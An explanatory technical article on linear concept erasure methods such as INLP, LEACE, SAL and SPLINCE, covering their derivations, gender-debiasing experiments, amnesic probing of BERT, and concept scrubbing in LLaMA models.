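# Linear concept erasure: INLP, LEACE and what removing a concept shows about a neural network's representations

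## What it means to erase a concept, and the first method: INLP

Linear concept erasure is a family of techniques that edit the vectors inside a neural network so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property of the input from them. This property, called the concept and written Z, might be the gender of the person a biography describes or the part of speech of a word. The techniques leave the network's weights unchanged.

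An input's representation at a given layer of a network is the vector the network computes for it there. In the older language systems where this research began, each word had one fixed vector, called its word embedding. Word2vec and GloVe embeddings, for example, commonly have 300 numbers per word. In later models such as BERT (2018), a word's vector also depends on the sentence around it. In both cases, nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers, so researchers have to test what a representation encodes.

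The standard test is a linear probe. A researcher records the representations of many inputs labeled for the concept, then trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the representation. For a concept with two values, the classifier computes w·x + b, where x is the representation, w is a learned weight vector and b is a learned constant. It predicts one value if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. If the classifier predicts well on new inputs, the concept is linearly readable at that layer. Probes began as diagnostic tools, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how developers later adapted them into safety monitors for signs such as deceptive intent.

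One reason to remove information that a probe can read is fairness. A hiring system should not favor a candidate for their gender or race, and telling a model not to do so may not be enough. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found differences of up to 12% in interview rates between demographic groups when language models given realistic company details screened résumés, even with prompts warning against bias. Neutralizing race and gender directions inside the models, a method closely related to erasure, typically reduced the difference to under 1%. The other reason is scientific. A probe shows that information is present but gives little evidence about whether the network uses it. Removing the information and observing whether the network's behavior changes seems like a more direct test.

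### Taking a direction out of a vector

If w has length 1, w·x measures how far x extends along w. Subtracting that much of w from x gives Px = x − (w·x)w. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), w·x is 2 and Px is (0.8, −0.6). Now w·Px = 0, and the same holds for any other x. Only the constant b remains, so the probe returns the same answer for every input.

The null space of w is the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero. In two dimensions it is a line perpendicular to w, and in 300 dimensions it is a 299-dimensional subspace. The map P projects vectors onto this null space, so applying it a second time changes nothing (P² = P).

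### Hand-picked directions

The early approach computed the direction from word pairs chosen by hand. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News, in which adding and subtracting word vectors completes the analogy in the paper's title. They took ten word pairs, among them she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and kept the direction that explained most of the variation among the ten differences. They then projected this gender direction out of words that ought to be neutral, such as occupations. They also adjusted pairs like grandmother and grandfather so that a neutral word such as "babysit" was equally far from both.

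If a word's bias is its component along the gender direction, this procedure removes all of it by construction. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed that this definition has a problem, which they called indirect bias. The word "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", even though neither sport is a gendered word.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information remains after debiasing. Projecting out one direction barely changes most distances between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". When they sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using gender labels, the clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted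 the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%.

These results count strongly against using the 2016 method as a fairness tool. But neither test used a linear classifier, so the results don't show whether the surviving information was linear.

### The INLP algorithm

Gonen and Goldberg also co-wrote *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which proposed Iterative Nullspace Projection, or INLP, as a replacement for hand-picked directions. The goal was linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess does. In the paper's version, the constant guess is the majority class and performance is measured by accuracy. If 60% of the biographies in a dataset describe men, no linear classifier may predict gender with more than 60% accuracy.

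Accuracy is a fairly lenient test of erasure. When 95% of inputs belong to one class, a probe can carry real information about the concept and still be no more accurate than always guessing that class. The later method LEACE uses a stricter definition of erasure based on prediction loss. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that erasure in this sense is equivalent to all classes having the same average representation.

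INLP runs as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the representations.
2. Project every representation onto the null space of the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, project again, and repeat.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the majority class, or after a fixed number of rounds. Multiply the projections together into one matrix P, and apply P to any new vector.

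The product of INLP's projections is itself a projection, which is not true of projections in general. Training starts from zero weights, and each step adds a multiple of some input vector to them. After the first round, every input lies in the null space of the first classifier, so the second classifier's weights must lie there too, at right angles to the first's. Each round therefore removes a new direction, exactly one for a binary concept. A concept with k values needs k weight vectors per classifier, so a round can remove up to k dimensions. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds on 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, which removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

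One round is rarely enough. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by the same amount on two coordinates, and the second coordinate has four times the variance of the first. A good classifier gives more weight to the less noisy first coordinate, so its weights point along (4, 1). Projecting that direction away leaves the direction (1, −4), along which the class averages still differ, so a second classifier can use the difference. The second round removes this direction too, leaving nothing of either coordinate. Removing only the direction (1, 1), which joins the two averages, would have made the averages equal and kept one dimension.

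The problem in this toy example is general. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) showed for linear regression that the direction that best predicts a concept usually differs from the one whose removal makes prediction impossible, so INLP can delete more dimensions than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens et al., 2022) examined support vector machines, the linear classifiers mostly used in the original INLP work, and traced the problem to the points near the boundary between the classes. Those points determine the classifier's direction, while most of each class hardly influences it.

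INLP does not fully remove some concepts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it to a signal in language models that predicts whether an answer is correct, and measured how often a probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one (0.5 is chance). After 32 rounds, the score had fallen from 0.766 to 0.58 in GPT-2 and from 0.908 to 0.75 in Qwen2-7B.

### Gender in word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They labeled the 7,500 words furthest toward "he" on the he–she direction as male-biased and the 7,500 furthest toward "she" as female-biased, added 7,500 neutral words, and ran 35 rounds. Before INLP, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, as expected, because the labels came from a direction in the same space. Afterwards, accuracy was 49.3%, about chance.

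After ten rounds of INLP, linear accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after the older approach of removing ten directions defined by Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs. Much of the information that the hand-picked directions miss is therefore linear, and a trained classifier can find it.

Other measures changed less. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the erased vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's neighbor test, which correlates a profession's original bias with the share of its 100 nearest neighbors that were originally biased the same way. The correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, so professions such as "nurse" still tended to be near words that originally had the same bias.

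The INLP paper reported that distances between the erased vectors unexpectedly agreed better with human judgments of word similarity than distances between the originals, with the correlation on a standard test rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Its tentative explanation was that gender had been distorting the similarities. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the experiment and found that most of the gain came from having fewer dimensions. Thirty-five projections along random directions, chosen without regard to gender, raised the score to 0.447 on average, and eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random projections gave 0.486. They also found that one projection along the difference between class averages cut two-class accuracy to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. Much of what the remaining rounds did to the vectors therefore had little to do with gender, which is a problem for anyone who uses INLP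 to test what a model relies on.

### Gender in biographies

The second main experiment was closer to a real application and used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into a vector, and a linear classifier predicted the profession from it. Ravfogel and colleagues measured bias by the gap in true positive rates between men and women. For surgeons, this is the share of male surgeons the classifier correctly labels as surgeons, minus the same share for female surgeons. They combined the 28 gaps by taking their root mean square.

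After INLP had trained 300 gender classifiers in sequence, the profession classifier was refitted on what was left of the BERT vectors. The gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the proportion of women in it fell from 0.883 to 0.470. With plain word counts in place of BERT vectors, the gap also shrank, from 0.203 to 0.124, but accuracy rose slightly, from 78.2% to 80.1%.

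How much INLP reduces task accuracy depends heavily on how strongly the concept is correlated with the task labels. In a controlled test on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues varied the correlation between the author's dialect (African American or Standard American English) and positive or negative sentiment. With no correlation, INLP reduced sentiment accuracy by one point. When 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English and 80% of the negative ones in Standard American English, accuracy dropped from 84% to 67%, while the gap between the groups fell from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from using dialect as a shortcut to predict sentiment, which a fair classifier should not do.

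Both experiments relied on the argument that if a network's last layer is linear and its input is linearly guarded, the layer should be unable to use the concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) later proved this for tasks with two classes, under certain assumptions, and showed that it can fail with more. For example, points could be split equally among the four quadrants of a plane, with Z taking one value in the upper right and lower left and another value in the other two. Both groups have the same average, so the best linear model of Z is a constant. But a four-class linear classifier can identify the quadrant, which determines Z. A classifier with 28 professions has more than enough classes for this to happen.

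### Limits the authors stated

Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that guardedness holds over a dataset as a whole, so gender might be unreadable across all biographies but still readable among the nurses. To counter this in the biographies experiment, they trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a two-valued task and a two-valued concept are associated, no edit can guard the concept linearly both overall and within each task class unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task.

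The 2020 paper also warned that INLP needs a large training sample from the same distribution as the data it will be used on, which the paper called hard to achieve in practice. Removing linear information may coincide with better scores on fairness measures, but INLP does not guarantee this for any of them, and "the burden of verification remains on the user". INLP also does not prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering the concept. In the paper's word-vector test, a nonlinear classifier still reached 85.0% accuracy.

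## LEACE: the smallest edit that defeats every linear classifier

Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE) removes a concept without training classifiers, whereas INLP trains one after another to find the directions to remove. In the *LEACE* paper, Belrose and colleagues gave an exact condition for linear guardedness that depends only on averages, then derived the smallest edit that meets it.

### The equal-means theorem

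The theorem is that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its class means are equal. A concept is linearly guarded if no linear predictor has a lower average loss, a measure of how bad predictions are, than the best constant prediction. This must hold for every convex loss. Convex losses curve upward, and they include squared error and cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimizes.

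The proof that equal class means are enough uses Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average). With a convex loss, any linear predictor's average loss on the inputs of one class is at least its loss at that class's mean. If all the classes have the same mean, the predictor's output at the mean is the same for every class. A constant predictor that always gives this output therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

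To prove the converse, suppose the best linear predictor under cross-entropy loss is a constant. It then gives each class i a probability equal to its base rate pᵢ. Because it is optimal, the derivative of the loss with respect to its weights is zero. For class i, this derivative is the average of (pᵢ − Zᵢ)X, where Zᵢ is 1 for inputs in class i and 0 for the rest. Setting it to zero gives pᵢE[X] = pᵢE[X | class i], so the mean of class i equals the overall mean.

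That derivative is also, apart from its sign, the covariance between the representation and the label Zᵢ, so the class means are equal exactly when the covariance is zero. We can therefore test a claim about infinitely many classifiers by checking whether every entry in a finite table of covariances is zero.

### Deriving the eraser

The table is the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, with one column per class. An affine edit r(x) = Ax + b turns it into AΣ_XZ, so the edit guards the concept exactly when A sends every column to zero. Each column is the class mean minus the overall mean, multiplied by the class frequency. The columns sum to zero, so for a concept with k classes they span at most k − 1 dimensions. LEACE removes 17 dimensions for the 18 part-of-speech tags on which INLP removed 360.

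Many maps satisfy this condition, including the useless one that sends every vector to the same point. Belrose and colleagues chose the map with the smallest mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the data's covariance matrix, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, the whitened cross-covariance. The calculation has three steps.

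1. Subtract the overall mean from x and whiten the result. Whitened data have variance 1 in every direction, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
2. Project onto the subspace that correlates with the label.
3. Unwhiten this part and subtract it from x.

LEACE whitens the data because the edit should replace each coordinate with the closest quantity that is uncorrelated with the label. Perpendicular directions can be correlated in raw data, but in whitened data directions are perpendicular exactly when they are uncorrelated, so a perpendicular projection gives the least-squares answer. The same map is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, so users don't have to decide in advance which coordinates matter most.

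In the original coordinates, the result is an oblique projection. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to r(x) = x − u[v·(x − E[x])]/(v·u), where u is the difference between the class means, Σ is the data's covariance matrix, and v = Σ⁻¹u is the direction that least-squares regression uses to predict the label. LEACE measures a vector along v and subtracts along u, whereas an orthogonal projection uses the same direction for both. Earlier work had assumed orthogonal projections because they move a point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But guardedness only determines which directions the map must send to zero, so LEACE can choose the subspace in which the edited vectors land to keep the edit small.

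### A worked example

This example applies the formula to two equally likely Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, the covariance matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. The gap between the means adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate, so the total covariance is [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). It leaves the second coordinate unchanged because its mean is the same in both classes. It replaces the first coordinate with x₂/2, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂ over the whole dataset, whereas the orthogonal projection replaces it with zero.

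INLP starts with the best linear classifier, which points along (2, −1) and is about 92% accurate. Removing that direction leaves the class means at ±(0.2, 0.4), and a new classifier can still reach about 61% accuracy. The second round removes the only direction left, which also destroys x₂, even though x₂ never differed between the classes.

| Edit | Result | Mean squared change | Best linear accuracy afterwards |
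|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 92% |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 50% |
| Orthogonal projection along the mean difference | (0, x₂) | 2 | 50% |
| INLP, one round | the component along (1, 2) | 1.2 | 61% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 50% |

Oblique projections can lengthen vectors, as in this example, where (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors in some models grew without limit. They solved this by blending in just enough of the orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from rising. The blend still erases the concept because both projections send Σ_XZ to zero, so any weighted average of them does too.

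### Other methods and the test on BERT

Mean Projection reached guardedness in one step before LEACE did. It is the orthogonal projection in the table, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared it with INLP on word vectors. With more than two classes, it needs one projection fewer than there are classes.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) proposed Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL). SAL uses singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the concept, then projects away the top ones, using a threshold to set how many. By the equal-means theorem, SAL guarantees guardedness if it removes every direction with a nonzero singular value. For a two-valued concept, it is then the same as Mean Projection. Both methods use orthogonal projections, so their edits are generally larger than LEACE's.

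RLACE, from Ravfogel and colleagues' *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treats erasure as a game between a linear classifier and a projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions. Training alternates between gradient steps that lower the classifier's loss and steps that change the projection to raise it. Projection matrices do not form a convex set, which makes the optimization unreliable, so RLACE searches a larger convex set that contains them. For linear regression, the game can be solved exactly by removing the covariance between representation and label, but Ravfogel and colleagues had no such formula for classification.

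Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with RLACE and INLP on BERT vectors of the biographies from the INLP paper. By removing one dimension, LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. RLACE came close with a small edit, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster than RLACE.

Accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women dropped from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy slightly, to 78.1%, but it also raised the true positive rate gap to 0.158, which reversed about two thirds of the earlier reduction.

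This is probably because guardedness holds only over the whole dataset. True positive rates compare men and women within a profession, and a refitted classifier can use any differences that remain there.

### When the concept is correlated with the task

A second example shows how large those differences can be. Let the representation be (y, z), where the task label y and the concept z are each +1 or −1, equally often, and have a correlation of 0.6. LEACE returns (y − 0.6z, 0). The average of y − 0.6z is zero for both values of z, so z is linearly guarded over the whole dataset. But among cases with y = 1, the first coordinate is 0.4 when z = 1 and 1.6 when z = −1, so it determines z exactly. LEACE added this dependence on z to a coordinate that was originally just y.

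Equal means do not limit accuracy either. The sign of y − 0.6z always equals y, and y equals z in 80% of cases, so a threshold at zero guesses z correctly 80% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because the 20% of cases on the wrong side lie four times as far from zero as the others and, under a convex loss, cancel the benefit of classifying the others correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had warned of the same weakness in Mean Projection, where a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of the class and leave the classes partly separable. They proposed Tukey medians, which outliers move less, but these take too long to compute exactly in hundreds of dimensions. The guarantee in this section's heading therefore covers linear classifiers fitted by minimizing a convex loss, as almost all linear probes are, but not every possible linear classifier.

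He and colleagues call the information that remains within task classes conditional leakage. They explain it by splitting the covariance between representation and concept into two parts. The first is the covariance within each task class, and the second arises because the task classes have different means and contain different proportions of the concept. LEACE makes the two parts sum to zero. If the task is still linearly readable and is correlated with the concept, the second part is not zero, so the first must also be nonzero to cancel it.

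They measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was whether the image showed a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. Each score is the probability that a classifier ranks an image with a tube above one without, so 0.5 is chance.

After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. An attacker with only the erased vectors scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. But among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771, or 0.606 when limited to logistic regression. Someone auditing the release could easily have missed this remaining leak by checking only the first two results.

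Some of that linear leak came from applying the eraser to new patients. LEACE makes the means equal only on the sample it was fitted to, and the error on new data grows with the number of dimensions relative to the sample size. When He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the released vectors, logistic regression still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. The leak expected from the theory is real here but small. Most of the 0.771 depended on nonlinear classifiers, which LEACE's guarantee does not cover.

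The loss in task performance was larger, with a linear classifier's score for detecting a collapsed lung falling from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues proposed a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes only the covariance within each task class, and the score with this variant was 0.865. In the (y, z) example, by a similar calculation, TC-LEACE returns (y, 0.6y), which leaves the task label intact and allows z to be guessed only through y. This is a better target when the recipient will learn the diagnosis anyway, since hiding what the diagnosis implies then protects nobody. However, TC-LEACE gives up guardedness over the whole dataset, so it is less suited to a fairness goal that requires equal average scores for both groups. Its benefit also depends on a strong correlation. Over 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly correlated, the planned test of TC-LEACE's advantage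 did not reach significance.

Knowing the concept label of every input makes an even smaller edit possible. Belrose and colleagues showed that regressing the representation on the label and subtracting the fitted part gives the guarded vectors closest to the originals. In the Gaussian example, the size of this edit is 1, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. But the edit then depends directly on the label, and He and colleagues found that such a regression increased conditional leakage on the X-rays. A neural network attacker's score within diagnosis groups was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on unedited vectors.

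### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, addressed the damage to the task with a method called SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it makes the covariance with the concept zero, but it also keeps the covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the maps that do both, SPLINCE picks the one that changes the data least. A solution exists as long as the two covariances do not share a direction.

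In the (y, z) example, SPLINCE returns the vector (1, 0.6) multiplied by (y − 0.6z)/0.64. This output has the same covariance with y as the original vector, but the only information in it is the number y − 0.6z, which LEACE also keeps, so the two methods have the same conditional leakage.

Holstege and colleagues proved more generally that two projections with the same null space give the same predictions once a linear model is refitted on their outputs without regularization (a penalty on large weights). An invertible linear map converts one projection's output into the other's, so the refitted model can compensate for the difference. LEACE, full SAL and SPLINCE have the same null space. On the X-rays, LEACE and SPLINCE differed by at most 0.009 for refitted linear classifiers.

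The choice does matter when the refitting uses regularization or when nobody refits the later layers, as is usual inside a language model. Holstege and colleagues tested the second case on Llama models with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score, high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to erase the stereotype and keep the fact. The table gives the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no influence.

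| Edit to the last layer | Llama 2 7B: stereotype / fact | Llama 2 13B: stereotype / fact | Llama 3 8B: stereotype / fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 / 15.71 | 3.84 / 20.2 | 3.98 / 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.87 / 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.88 / 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 / 24.27 | 0.81 / 33.24 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three edits nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes. LEACE kept more of the factual influence than SAL in every model, as expected from a smaller edit. SPLINCE kept the most, but in the two Llama 2 models it raised the factual influence well above its original level. That increase may be welcome for debiasing, but in an experiment meant to change only one concept it is a side effect, as a decrease would be.

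Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when preserving this covariance helps. Preserving it can force larger changes elsewhere in the vector, and SPLINCE sometimes failed when they applied it to middle layers.

Another approach separates the concept from the task before erasing anything. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much of the task's readability is lost when LEACE erases the concept, then train a transformation of the representation that reduces this overlap. Applying it before existing erasers raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the combination of task and concept values with the lowest accuracy, by an average of 21.89 points at similar levels of concept leakage. However, the transformation must be trained, whereas LEACE is computed from a formula. It also cannot avoid the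 conflict that He and colleagues proved between guarding a concept overall and guarding it within task classes.

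## Does the model use what was erased?

A probe can read information that has no effect on the network's output. Each layer responds to only some directions in the vectors it receives, and a probe may be reading the others. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) proposed testing whether a model uses a concept by erasing the concept from the model's internal vectors as it runs and measuring how its behavior changes.

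A drop in performance measures how much the model used the concept if the edit removes the concept, removes nothing else, and leaves vectors similar enough to the later layers' usual input for those layers to respond normally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes amnesic probing as dependent on an eraser that can remove a concept surgically. If part of the concept survives the edit, the test can miss real use. Removing other information or giving later layers unusual vectors causes the opposite error, because both lower performance even if the model doesn't use the concept.

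### Part of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase six linguistic properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer, whose vectors go straight to the layer that predicts words. BERT saw whole sentences, including the word it had to output, and got about 94% of words right before any erasure. A random control removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, to show how much damage any edit of that size does. A restored-label control attached a code for the correct label to each erased vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy fell because the label was missing, it should recover.

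| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after INLP | Random control | Restored labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (a word's grammatical role) | 738 | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
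| Named entities | 133 | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Removing coarse part of speech cut word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, far below the random control. Removing phrase boundaries did not reduce accuracy, although probes predicted them with about 85% accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that high probe accuracy does not establish that the model uses a property.

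That null result holds for one layer and one unusual task, in which BERT could see the word it had to produce. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.71% before any erasure. Erasing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%, while the random control lowered it to 57.27%, so BERT may use that information slightly.

The errors in the hidden-word test also looked like those of a model that had lost information about part of speech. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions and from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners, but only from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". These errors may instead come partly from losing evidence for particular words. English has few conjunctions, so their class mean probably lies close to the direction that predicts "and". Removing this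 direction deletes evidence for that word as well as for its grammatical class.

### False positives from correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) generalized this concern in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A probe learns whatever helps it separate the labels, including features that merely correlate with the concept. They proved that a probe can use these correlated features even when the concept's own features separate the labels perfectly.

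Suppose one coordinate of a representation encodes gender and another encodes profession. A support vector machine trained as a probe for gender finds the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest points. If profession is correlated with gender among those points, giving profession a little weight widens the gap, so the probe uses both coordinates. INLP then projects away a direction that combines the two, which mixes gender into the profession coordinate. A classifier that used only the profession coordinate now receives some gender information as well.

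To test the effect, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers not to use the concept, by giving them data in which the concept had a single value and so could not help with the task. They then froze the classifiers and ran INLP on data in which the task and concept labels matched at a chosen rate, from 50% (no correlation) upward. An eraser that removed only the concept would have left the classifiers' accuracy unchanged.

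In their synthetic dataset, the task was to detect a number word in a sentence, and the concept was the sentence's length. Accuracy eventually fell to chance at every matching rate, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to detect contradictions, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Accuracy fell to chance wherever the labels were correlated. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%. Under amnesic probing, all of these drops would wrongly count as evidence that the model used the concept.

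Stopping INLP early doesn't reliably help. On the synthetic data with an 80% matching rate, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. The random control is unlikely to reveal this problem, since random directions rarely align with the features a classifier needs.

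LEACE fixes part of this problem. The collapse on uncorrelated synthetic data most likely came from unnecessary projections, and LEACE removes only one dimension for a two-valued concept. But it can't fix the effect of correlated labels. When the concept and the task are correlated, the concept's class means usually differ along the task features too. Guardedness requires equal class means, so any affine eraser that achieves it must change those features, even if the model never used the concept.

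In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, a logistic classifier that uses only the task coordinate, with a weight of 3, still classifies every example correctly after LEACE. Yet its cross-entropy loss rises from 0.05 to 0.21, which could be mistaken for evidence that it uses the erased concept. SPLINCE can protect a chosen task label, but this is of limited help when the task is to predict any word in a vocabulary.

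### How much the answer depends on the eraser

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the BERT experiments with different erasers. Each random control in the table removes as many directions as the method above it.

| Edit to BERT's last layer | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
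|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.6% | 72.95% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean Projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random control for Mean Projection | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

For dependency labels and fine part of speech, random projections hurt BERT more than INLP did. This doesn't mean that BERT ignores these properties, because INLP removed too much for the comparison to be informative. For dependency labels, INLP used 779 projections, but BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. That many random directions span the whole space, so the control deleted the entire vector. For fine part of speech, the control used 765 directions and left almost nothing.

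With LEACE, all three properties pass the random control, but the estimates are much smaller. The loss from erasing coarse part of speech is about 4 points, compared with 21 for INLP in the same study and 32 in the original. The order also changes. In Elazar and colleagues' INLP results, the loss is slightly larger for dependency labels (87 points) than for fine part of speech (82 points), but with LEACE it is 7 points for dependency labels and 23 for fine part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reported a single run of each experiment, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise, and Mean Projection gives the same order as LEACE.

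The choice of eraser also changes where in the network a concept seems to matter. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, so a researcher relying on it would have placed the model's use of part of speech too early in the network.

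Neither of the original controls fully solves the problem. After INLP removed fine part of speech in the replication, restoring the labels brought accuracy back to 92.23%, even though the same edit failed the random control. The retrained output layer can learn to use what remains of the vector, so the recovery may not come from the labels alone. Retraining the layer without the labels would show how much of the recovery depends on them.

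The random control has the reverse weakness with LEACE, because a dozen random directions out of 768 usually contain very little of a vector. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a clear case of this in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from 2024. When they removed ten directions associated with a text's language, the accuracy of an already trained language probe fell from 100% to 35.7%. Removing ten random directions left it at 100%, but removing the ten directions with the most variance, chosen without language labels, lowered it to 36.4%. Some of those high-variance directions may well carry language information, but the random control alone would have made the first result look far more specific to the language directions than it was.

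A fairer control matches the size of the edit as well as the number of directions. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LEACE with random edits of equal energy, which is roughly the amount of squared length removed. Erasing negation at layer 11 of BERT reduced the distances between paired sentences that differ in negation by about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the control, which is good evidence that the edit targets negation. But distances between vectors don't measure behavior, so the evidence that the model uses negation comes from separate tests. In one, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%.

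### Concept scrubbing and models that stop working

Other layers can still use a concept that has been erased from one layer, and later layers can sometimes rebuild it. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. The procedure fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, and runs the edited vectors through to the next layer, where it fits another. It fits the erasers in sequence because each edit changes the vectors that later layers produce, so erasers all fitted on the unedited model would not work.

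"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" reports experiments that scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and as many again to test them. The scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The word-frequency baseline predicts each token from its frequency alone.

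| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word-frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
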